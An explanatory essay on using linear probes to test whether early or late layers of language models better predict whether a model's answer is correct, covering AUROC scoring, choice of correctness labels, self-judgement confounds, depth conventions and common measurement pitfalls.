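# Do early or late layers of a language model better predict whether its answer is correct? Testing with linear probes

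## The question, and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model answers a question by continuing the text, and a researcher who knows the right answer can mark the result correct or incorrect. Between reading the question and writing the answer, the model computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, in successive stages called layers. In linear probing, a researcher trains a very simple classifier on the activations of one layer and tests how well it predicts some property. Here the property is whether the model's answer will be correct, and the question is whether early or late layers predict it better.

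A researcher can ask Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" and copy its activations at layer 3 and layer 30 before it writes anything. The researcher then tries to predict from each set of activations whether the answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on six open models, with thousands of questions about trivia, cities, birth years, Olympic medals and arithmetic. They took the activations from the last token of the prompt, so the classifier's input included none of the answer text.

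Most people would probably expect layer 30 to be the better predictor, because by then the model has done nearly all of its computation and is about to produce its first word. But layer 3 could be better if the wording of a question already shows how hard it is, for example by naming a small English town rather than a capital city. A few layers may be enough to detect that, and the last layers may be devoted to selecting the next word.

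Either result seems to reveal something about how the model reasons. Better prediction from late layers suggests that the early layers only process the question and the later ones work out the answer, while better prediction from early layers suggests that the model's success can be predicted before it starts working out the answer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a study of how transformers learn reasoning tasks, draws a similar inference. It trains a probe at each layer to predict the answer and takes high accuracy at a layer to mean that the reasoning is complete there. A correctness probe gives less direct evidence about reasoning, because it predicts only whether the answer is right and doesn't need to identify the answer.

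### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). The vector at each position then passes through the layers in order. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from the vector and adding the result back in, and later interpretability work has largely adopted this description. The vector that accumulates these additions is called the residual stream.

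Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP). Leaving aside a rescaling step, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the state h at one token position after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Applying the same rule all the way down gives a running sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + every attention and feed-forward output from layer 1 to layer ℓ

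where h(0) is the vector for the token itself. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention reads the current position and all earlier ones, which makes it the only route by which anything about "Hungerford" can reach the end of the prompt.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains a restriction on that route. An attention head at layer 3 can draw only on what the preceding positions hold at the same depth. If the model retrieves a fact about Hungerford at layer 15, at the position of the town's name, the retrieved fact cannot reach layer 3 at the last prompt token. Anything the probe finds there depends on only three rounds of attention between positions.

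A single layer can add a lot of information to a token's vector. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models chains of arithmetic steps, some with a wrong intermediate result inserted, and trained probes to tell the corrupted chains from the clean ones. On the last token's initial vector, before the first layer, the probes performed exactly at chance, as expected, since that vector represents only the token itself. After one layer, they had closed about four fifths of the gap between chance and perfect separation.

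The running sum also affects the comparison between layers, because "the activations at layer 30" normally means the total up to that point, including what the first 29 layers added. Elhage and colleagues write that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this. A signal that layer 5 produced may therefore still be readable at layer 30, so a high score there does not show which layer produced the signal.

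### The linear probe

A linear probe takes the vector h from one layer and one token position and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of d weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ maps w · h + b to a value p between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The researcher fits a new w and b at each layer without changing the language model. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it a question's activations lie.

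Linear probes are deliberately simple. A more powerful classifier might compute the property itself from other information in the layer, and its success would then reflect the classifier's abilities more than the layer's contents. If a linear probe succeeds, the property is linearly readable. Failure is harder to interpret because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

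There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression starts from a set of questions with known outcomes and adjusts w and b until the estimated probabilities match those outcomes as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations over all the questions that the model answered correctly, averages them again over all those it answered incorrectly, and subtracts:

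w = μ(correct) − μ(incorrect)

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this second method, scoring each new question by its position along w relative to the midpoint between the two means. Their probes performed robustly with as few as 160 example questions.

The two methods can yield different directions from the same data, even when the resulting probes are about equally accurate. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which the direction of the property of interest partly overlaps with that of an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts its w to cancel the interference, while the difference of means does not tilt because the unrelated feature averages out within each class. In the paper's experiments on true and false statements, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but adding their directions to the model's activations to make it treat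 false statements as true had very different effects. With probes trained on statements about cities, in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the logistic direction achieved 13% of the full effect and the difference of means 77%.

The practice of probing every layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, decreasing at almost every step. Processing cannot add information about an image that the image did not contain, so Alain and Bengio explained that later layers hold the same information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Even a network with random weights reduced the probe error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

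We can't assume that their rising curve holds for language models. Their probes predicted the image class, which the network was trained to output, whereas a language model is trained to predict text, not whether its own answers are correct. The argument about information also changes at a single token position, because attention keeps bringing in information from elsewhere in the prompt. The last prompt token can therefore hold more information at layer 10 than at layer 1.

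### Scoring the probe at each layer

Correctness probes are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it answered incorrectly. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose that probes at two layers score the same five questions as follows (the numbers are invented).

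| Question | Model's answer | Probe score, layer 3 | Probe score, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | correct | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | correct | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| D | incorrect | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| E | incorrect | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Pairing each of the three correct cases with each of the two incorrect ones gives six pairs. At layer 30, the correct case scores higher in five pairs, all except C against D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. At layer 3, the correct case scores higher in three pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. A tied pair would count as one half.

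Accuracy is less useful than AUROC here because it depends on the cut-off. The layer 30 probe classifies three of the five answers correctly with a cut-off of 0.5 and four with a cut-off of 0.3. A probe that labelled every answer as correct would also get three out of five, even though it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC would be 0.5. AUROC needs no cut-off, and a probe can't raise it by always guessing the more common outcome, which matters because models differ a good deal in how often they are right.

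Any comparison of early and late layers uses the depth profile, a curve showing the AUROC for every layer. The horizontal axis is often depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers, so that models of different sizes can be shown on the same plot. In a 32-layer model, layer 3 has a depth of 0.09 and layer 30 has a depth of 0.94.

The profile depends on the probe as well as on the model. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, the fitting method hardly mattered, with logistic regression averaging 0.721 and the difference of means 0.724. It mattered more in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, where Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) appended "True" or "False" to a model's answer and trained probes to detect whether that verdict was right. On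 trivia questions, logistic regression beat the difference of means by 0.07 to 0.11 in all three of their models, though it had the benefit of standardised activations. The best layer also differed. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, it was layer 20 for logistic regression and layer 26 for the difference of means. Judging by the best layer alone would therefore place the signal at a depth of 0.71 or 0.93 in the same model, depending on the probe.

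### Three claims to keep apart

A high AUROC at some layer can lead to three different conclusions: that the layer predicts correctness, that it represents correctness, or that it does the reasoning.

Prediction is the weakest of these claims. A layer predicts correctness if a probe trained on its activations does better than chance at ranking new questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly. This is true even if the probe relies on how obscure the topic is.

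A layer represents correctness, in the sense meant here, if its activations carry information about whether this model's answer is right beyond what such stand-ins provide. The word "represent" has no settled meaning. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort its uses across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three levels: a state carries information, it holds that information in a usable form, or the system actually uses it. They treat linear decoding as a typical test of the middle level. A probe can therefore show that something that tracks correctness is available in a usable form, but not what that something is or whether the model uses it. Information that bears on correctness can also be readable at a layer without predicting correctness. In the arithmetic experiment of Goel and colleagues, probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above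 0.98, but at the same layer they were close to chance at telling which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer.

A probe score does not measure the operations a layer performs, so it cannot show that the layer does the reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes trained to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems were near chance in the early layers and perfect at layer 32, at 80% of the network's depth. The format of the tasks explained the whole separation, and causal experiments found no functional link between it and the model's reasoning. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some final-layer tokens, although changing those tokens no longer affected the output. In the middle layers, changing certain tokens flipped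 the model's answer, although probes recovered little from them.

Evidence about reasoning therefore has to come from interventions, in which a researcher alters the activations and observes the effect on the answer. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, and that other parts of the network may partly compensate for the damage, so the measured effect also reflects their response.

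## What counts as correct: choosing the label

Two studies can both report that a probe predicts correctness but use different labels to train it. The usual label records whether the model's answer matches the reference answer, but a model can give different answers to the same question because it normally generates text by sampling, or drawing each token at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always choosing the most probable token.

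Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, define several labels on this basis. Greedy correctness records whether the single greedy answer is right. The success rate comes from sampling K answers and counting the correct ones:

success rate = number of correct answers / K

The model solves a question under majority voting if the most common of its K answers is right, and under pass@K if at least one of them is right.

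Other labels do not grade the model's answers at all. A researcher can supply an answer and record whether it is true, as Marks and Tegmark did with their true and false statements. Agreement labels ignore the reference answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, groups sampled answers by meaning and computes their semantic entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. H is 0 when all the samples agree and grows as they spread over more answers, and a cut-off divides the questions into low and high uncertainty. Self-judgement needs no reference answer either, since the researcher simply asks the model whether its answer is correct.

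### One question, ten samples

In a made-up example, a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" and writes a line or two of working before it answers. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, gives 408, the correct answer. But ten sampled responses end in 398 six times, 408 three times and 418 once. This can happen because greedy decoding doesn't always lead to the most likely final answer. When the researcher asks the model whether 408 is correct, it answers "No".

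| Label | What the researcher checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy correctness | Is the greedy answer 408? | correct |
| Success rate | What share of the samples end in 408? | 0.3 |
| Majority vote | Is the most common answer 408? | incorrect |
| Pass@10 | Does any sample end in 408? | correct |
| Supplied answer | Is 398, which the researcher inserted, right? | incorrect |
| Agreement | How large is the semantic entropy? | 0.90 |
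| Self-judgement | Does the model accept its greedy answer? | incorrect |

The shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.90 using natural logarithms, where the maximum for ten samples is 2.30. With a cut-off of 1, this question would count as low-uncertainty, although seven of the ten samples are wrong.

Success rate, majority vote, pass@10 and entropy describe the whole set of samples. A researcher can also label each sample separately, but the last prompt token is then the wrong place to probe. Its activations are the same for all ten samples, so a probe there cannot separate the three correct samples from the seven incorrect ones.

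The probes in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* predict the answer itself, whereas none of these labels identifies it. Such a probe might detect that the model is about to write 398 without indicating that 398 is wrong.

### The model's success and human difficulty

The choice of label affects the score. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt and averaged the AUROC over three mathematics benchmarks. For three models, they compared labels based on the greedy answer with labels based on a majority vote over five samples.

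| Model | Greedy: share correct | Greedy: AUROC | Majority: share correct | Majority: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

They suggest that greedy correctness is usually easier to predict because it contains no sampling noise, but the reverse is true by a wide margin for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the gaps are large enough that AUROCs from studies with different labels aren't directly comparable.

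Human difficulty is another distinct target. The same study used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores estimated from secondary-school students' results. The researchers trained some probes to predict these scores and others to predict each model's success rate. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model with adjustable effort, the correlation for success fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, while the correlation for human difficulty hardly changed.

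Noise in the labels could account for part of this gap. GPT-OSS-20B had five samples per question, so the standard error of each success rate could be as high as √(0.25/5), or 0.22. The Qwen2.5-Math models had 50 samples per question, which lowers the maximum to 0.07, but their probes still reached only 0.64 for success, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty. The human scores were also worse than the success probes at predicting which questions GPT-OSS-20B would fail. A probe that predicts human difficulty very accurately may therefore not be a good predictor of correctness.

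An earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), found a difference in the same direction. Its best correlation was 0.88 for difficulty scores derived from people and 0.58 for scores derived from other language models' results. The two sets of scores covered different problems, however, so the later comparison on identical problems is stronger evidence.

### When correctness and self-judgement conflict

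A model usually judges its right answers to be correct more often than its wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness could learn to predict the model's own judgement instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this on cases where the model's judgement of its answer was wrong.

Lu sampled eight answers per question from four open models, using mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film role. From each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu took one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. A pair stayed in the data only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the film questions produced these counts:

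| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 769 | 143 |
| Answer is incorrect | 370 | 542 |

The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its correctness. Lu fitted two directions at each layer, writing μ for the mean activation of a group:

w(self-judgement) = ½ [μ(correct, accepted) − μ(correct, rejected)] + ½ [μ(incorrect, accepted) − μ(incorrect, rejected)]

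w(correctness) = ½ [μ(correct, accepted) − μ(incorrect, accepted)] + ½ [μ(correct, rejected) − μ(incorrect, rejected)]

Each direction varies one property while holding the other fixed. Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on another, using only correct answers that the model rejected and incorrect answers that it accepted. Averaged over depths from 0.40 to 0.80, the self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.44. This was below chance in all eight comparisons, so the direction tended to score the accepted incorrect answers higher than the rejected correct ones.

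An ordinary difference-of-means probe, fitted using only correctness labels, made the same mistake, ranking the accepted wrong answer above the rejected right one in 57% to 87% of pairs.

Lu's explanation treats each activation as a sum of separate contributions. Leaving out noise and an interaction term,

x = α·o·v(correctness) + β·s·v(self-judgement)

where o is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, s is +1 for an accepted answer and −1 for a rejected one, and α and β are the strengths of the two contributions. If the model accepts a share p of its correct answers and a share q of its incorrect ones, the difference of means is

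μ(correct) − μ(incorrect) = 2α·v(correctness) + 2(p − q)β·v(self-judgement)

In the table above, p is 0.84 and q is 0.41, so the probe's direction contains a good deal of self-judgement even though the researcher never supplied that label. Both terms push the score the right way on most answers, and the probe looks accurate, but on conflict cases they oppose each other and the stronger one decides the ranking. The direction that holds self-judgement fixed can also fail if v(correctness) and v(self-judgement) overlap and the self-judgement contribution is strong enough. Such failures seem to have been common. Even when Lu trained and tested within one subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases (Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, AUROC 0.69).

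The self-judgement and correctness directions both performed near chance in the early layers. Through the middle and late layers, the self-judgement direction improved, while the correctness direction stayed near chance or fell below it. So if an ordinary correctness probe at the answer token improves with depth, the reason may be that self-judgement becomes easier to read.

Lu's sample is unusual, so the result may not extend to every correctness probe. Qwen2.5-7B gave both right and wrong answers to only 1,101 of the 17,856 film questions, and the confidence rule excluded some of those. Lu also tested only differences of means, and a logistic probe might weight the two contributions differently. Self-judgement is also not a consistent measure across models. In the mathematics data, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 59% of its correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B rejected only 7%.

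Uncertainty is also distinct from correctness. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models four-option exam questions and measured the entropy of the probabilities assigned to the options. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features were more active for uncertain answers only, 255 for incorrect answers only, and 102 for both. All three types of feature were most distinctive in the last third of the layers. The strongest uncertainty features separated the groups of answers being compared by more than six standard deviations, but the incorrectness features separated theirs by less than 0.8. In the same model, an uncertainty label would probably give a much higher late-layer score than a correctness label, partly because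 the last layers produce the probabilities from which the researchers calculated uncertainty.

### Labels that combine an answer and a verdict

Correct answers may differ from incorrect ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can use these differences to tell them apart. Bhandari and colleagues designed their labels to prevent this by appending "True" or "False" to each answer and balancing the four combinations of appended word and answer correctness.

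| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| correct | True | 1 |
| correct | False | 0 |
| incorrect | True | 0 |
| incorrect | False | 1 |

Answer length alone no longer predicts the label, because correct and incorrect answers each appear equally often with label 1 and label 0. The appended word alone doesn't predict it either. A linear probe cannot combine correctness and the appended word by itself. If each adds a separate amount to the score, the two cases labelled 1 have the same total score as the two labelled 0, so the probe can't score both cases labelled 1 above both labelled 0. A linear probe can therefore succeed only at a layer where the model has already combined correctness and the appended word.

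The researchers trained on TriviaQA and tested without retraining on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. Their main results, shown here as AUROC, came from small neural networks instead of linear probes. The "binary" rows show results for networks trained to predict, at the end of the answer, whether it is correct.

| Model | Label | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | four-class | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
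| Gemma-2-2B | binary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | four-class | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | binary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | four-class | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | binary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The four-class label did better in five of the six transfer tests, which fits the idea that plain correctness labels encourage shortcuts specific to one dataset. But the comparison also changes the token, so the label may not explain all of the improvement. Unlike a linear probe, a neural network could also combine answer length with the appended word to recover the shortcut, a possibility that Bhandari and colleagues leave open. The best linear probes reached 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA.

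Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and then give a verdict of "Yes" or "No" on whether each program was correct. The program is correct if it passes its tests, and the verdict is correct if it matches the test result. If a model answers "No" about its own faulty program, the program is incorrect but the verdict is correct.

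Linear probes predicted both labels from the same token. On the LiveCodeBench problems, the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B was 0.84 for program correctness and 0.70 for verdict correctness. For GPT-OSS-20B the order reversed, with 0.79 for the program and 0.83 for the verdict. On a second benchmark, these probes still predicted program correctness somewhat, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.58, but the AUROC for verdict correctness fell to 0.48 in both models.

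A probe can score well over all programs without revealing much about whether an individual program is correct. In a test on three programming languages, Qwen3-Coder's probe reached 0.89 over all programs but only 0.55 when ranking programs written for the same problem. A probe at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code, also reached 0.89. These probes mostly detected which problems the model tends to solve.

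The same study distinguishes the model's verdict from whether that verdict is correct. In GPT-OSS-20B, a six-dimensional part of the activations largely controlled the verdict. Copying this part from one input to another at layers 17 to 21 produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of cases. But a probe restricted to those six dimensions predicted whether the verdict was correct with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in programming languages the probe had not been trained on.

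### Grading errors, lucky guesses and lopsided results

The labels come from grading the model's answers, so grading errors become label errors. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) grades short answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches the reference answer in the same order. A correct answer can score low because it is long or phrased differently.

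*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with a language model as grader. On 200 answers that three people also graded, the language model's agreement score with the human labels was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The answers were chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary answers. The choice of grader can still have a large effect on measured performance. One method, which detects wrong answers using the probability the model assigns to its own text, had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with the language model grader's labels, even though the answers and detection scores were the same. With another model and dataset, the same change of labels raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79.

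*DRIFT* (2026) describes text matching as unreliable, so it uses GPT-4o to grade answers. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, GPT-4 matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 examples. The label for some responses depends on how correctness is defined. Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification in 22% of samples on PopQA and about 1% on TriviaQA, and Bhandari and colleagues' text matching counted these requests as incorrect answers.

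Random grading errors have a predictable effect. Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, that a share b of those labelled incorrect are really right, and that the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true class. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

With a and b both at 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78. AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor at every layer, so the depth profile becomes flatter but its peak stays in place, apart from sampling noise. Systematic errors are a bigger problem because they can favor some layers over others. If the grader tends to mark long answers wrong, probes will score higher at layers where answer length is easy to read, even if those layers are no better at predicting correctness.

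Multiple-choice questions add lucky guesses. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 62% of the four-option questions correctly in the experiments of Patel and colleagues. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share k that it knows satisfies

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.62

so k is about 0.49, and about a fifth of the correct answers are lucky. A probe that perfectly detected whether the model knew the answer would then reach an AUROC of only about 0.90. Real models can often rule out some of the options, so this is a rough guide to the size of the problem.

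Base rates, the shares of correct and incorrect answers, also vary widely. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 14% of coding problems within five attempts, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 92% of mathematics problems right by majority vote. A lopsided split makes the AUROC estimate less certain, since a test set of 500 questions with 92% success contains only 40 failures. Balancing the data can change the task. Lu's method of taking one right and one wrong answer per question removes every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. It also prevents a probe from separating the two classes using information about the question alone, which would eliminate an early-layer signal based on the topic.

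### How the label can move the best layer

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. A probe at layer 5 can read only whether the topic is familiar, and a probe at layer 25 can read only whether the model's samples agree. The greedy answer is right on 50 questions, of which 40 have familiar topics and 35 have agreeing samples. Of the 50 questions it gets wrong, 15 have familiar topics and 25 have agreeing samples.

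With greedy correctness as the label, layer 5 ranks the right answer higher in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs and ties in 38%, for an AUROC of 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.60 for layer 25, so the early layer predicts better. With agreement as the label, layer 25 has an AUROC of 1 and becomes the best layer, even though the model and its activations have not changed.

Bhandari and colleagues report a shift that looks similar. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the best layer for the neural-network probe was 20 with four-class labels and 10 with plain correctness labels. The token also changed along with the label. The search began at layer 10, so the best layer for plain correctness could be even earlier. In the other two models, the best layer moved by only one or two layers. Lugoloobi and Russell found no shift in a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama, where layer 38 was best both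 for difficulty scores derived from people and for those derived from language models.

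## Which layers and which token: what a difference in depth can mean

Finding that a probe works best at layer 10 means little unless we know how many layers the model has. Layer 10 is at a relative depth of 0.36 in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, but only 0.13 in the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. The token position matters too, because a layer's activations at the end of the answer can reflect the answer as well as the question.

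### Defining early and late

Comparing models by relative depth assumes that larger models spread similar processing over more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* using Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, which have 28 and 48 layers. They fitted a linear map from each layer of the smaller model to each layer of the larger one and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 17 of the larger one.

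The best layer for predicting correctness may not follow this pattern. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes to detect wrong answers in three Qwen3 models. Reading before the answer, they found these median best layers across three datasets:

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Depth | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 |
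| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 53 | 0.83 | 11 |

They concluded that distance from the final layer describes the best position more consistently than relative depth. But this distance also varied by dataset, from 9 to 15 layers when probing before the answer and from 3 to 15 when probing after it. With only three models from one family, it makes sense to report both measures.

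Early and late bands are easier to compare than single best layers. If the bands are the first and last quarters of depth, they contain layers 1–7 and 22–28 in a 28-layer model, and layers 1–20 and 61–80 in an 80-layer model. Layer 10 is then early in the larger model and in neither band in the smaller one. The researcher should fix these boundaries before seeing any scores, or they could move one to include a convenient peak. Mrykhin and Malykh similarly fixed one version of their probe to a single layer, at a relative depth of 0.6, before running the experiments. The next section covers how to compare the bands statistically.

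Dividing the layers into quarters is a convention, and halves would also be defensible. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's contribution, relative to the size of the residual stream, dropped sharply near the middle. They also found that skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the model's computations at later tokens.

The layers a study measures also limit what it can find. Bhandari and colleagues started their search at layer 10, so they left out the whole first quarter of each of their three models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues covered the full depth but sampled every second layer in their smaller models and every fourth in their larger ones, which gives about five measurements in each quarter of an 80-layer model.

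Papers also calculate depth differently. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) numbers layers from zero and adds one before dividing, so layer 16 of 32 has a depth of 0.53 instead of 0.50. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) divides the index by the number of hidden states the model returns. If that number includes the embedding, the same index gives 16/33, or 0.48. These differences are small in a deep model, but one layer of a 12-layer model is 8% of its depth.

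### The embedding and the final normalisation

Software often returns one more set of activations than the model has layers. In *Last layer hidden state*, a question on the Hugging Face forum, a user gets 13 sets from the 12-layer GPT-2. The first is the embedding, the initial vector for each token. No layer has processed it yet, so it belongs at index 0 and should not be counted in the early band.

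The forum user wanted to know whether the last of the 13 came from before or after GPT-2's final normalisation. This step rescales the residual stream before the model converts it into scores for the next token. The common version, RMSNorm, is

Norm(h) = g · h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

where g is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h. Because each vector is divided by a measure of its own size, the step removes information about length. With both weights set to 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). A linear probe could tell them apart before the normalisation but not after it. The step could also help a probe if length was only adding noise.

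If the last point of a depth profile is measured after the model's final normalisation, a jump or drop there may come from the normalisation rather than the last layer. Researchers can avoid this by taking the last layer's output before the final normalisation, or by normalising the activations at every layer. The second option is similar to what happens inside the model, where the attention and feed-forward parts also take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. In either case, researchers need to check whether their software returns hidden states from before or after the final normalisation. Modular's software for running models, for example, has a documented option for each.

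### A layer that should score exactly 0.5

In many experiments, every prompt ends with the same text, such as "Answer:". The last prompt token is then the same for all questions, and so is its embedding. A probe trained on this embedding must give every question the same score, so every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

This makes the embedding a useful check for leaks. If the probe scores 0.6 at index 0, the activations differ in a way the researcher did not intend. Perhaps some prompts end with a question mark and others with a space, or the code copied activations from the wrong position or layer.

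Models that add a positional embedding to the initial vector, such as GPT-2, are an exception. Their vector at layer 0 contains the token's position as well as its identity, as *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) points out for the models it studies. The last prompt token's position gives the prompt's length, which can predict success. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted with an AUROC of 0.66 whether a model's program would pass its tests, compared with 0.88 for a probe on the last prompt token. In a model with positional embeddings, a score of about 0.66 at layer 0 could therefore reflect length alone. This does not apply to Llama models, which handle position inside attention.

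An AUROC below 0.5 can come from pooling the scores of different probes. In cross-validation, each probe is tested on questions left out of its training data. If those questions have few correct answers, the training data contain more, and the probe gives all the left-out questions slightly higher scores. In the pooled scores, incorrect answers then rank above correct ones a little too often. Calculating the AUROC separately for each probe and averaging the results avoids this.

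Passing the check does not rule out every mistake. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes code that inserted the start-of-text token twice. With this error, a probe on Mistral-7B was at chance (AUROC 0.53), and fixing it changed both the score and the selected layer. The duplicate token left the last token's embedding unchanged, so a probe at index 0 would not have revealed the error.

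### Question, answer or average

The three usual reading positions give the probe access to different text.

| Position | Text the probe can draw on | What the embedding alone can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | question | nothing, if all prompts share the token |
| End of the answer | question and answer | the answer's final token |
| Average over the answer | question and answer | the answer's mix of words |

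A probe at the last prompt token predicts whether the answer will be correct before any of the answer appears. The activations there depend only on the text up to that point (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026), so they are the same whichever answer is supplied to a question. *LUMOS* (2026), which compares one right and one wrong answer to each question, uses the activations at the last token of the answer instead.

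An early layer at the end of the answer can come late in the model's overall computation. The model runs through all its layers to produce each answer token, then takes that token as input. In a 32-layer model, layer 1 at the end of the answer can therefore use words that came out of layer 32 at earlier positions. This happens on a much larger scale when a model writes out its reasoning, which a later section covers.

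Correct and incorrect answers may end in different tokens, so a probe on the embedding (index 0) can score above 0.5 here without a leak. Its score measures how well the final token alone predicts correctness. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses the embedding in this way for a different label, the number of tokens the model has yet to write. The probe at index 0 did much worse than a probe on all the layers together, which showed that the information did not come from the current token alone.

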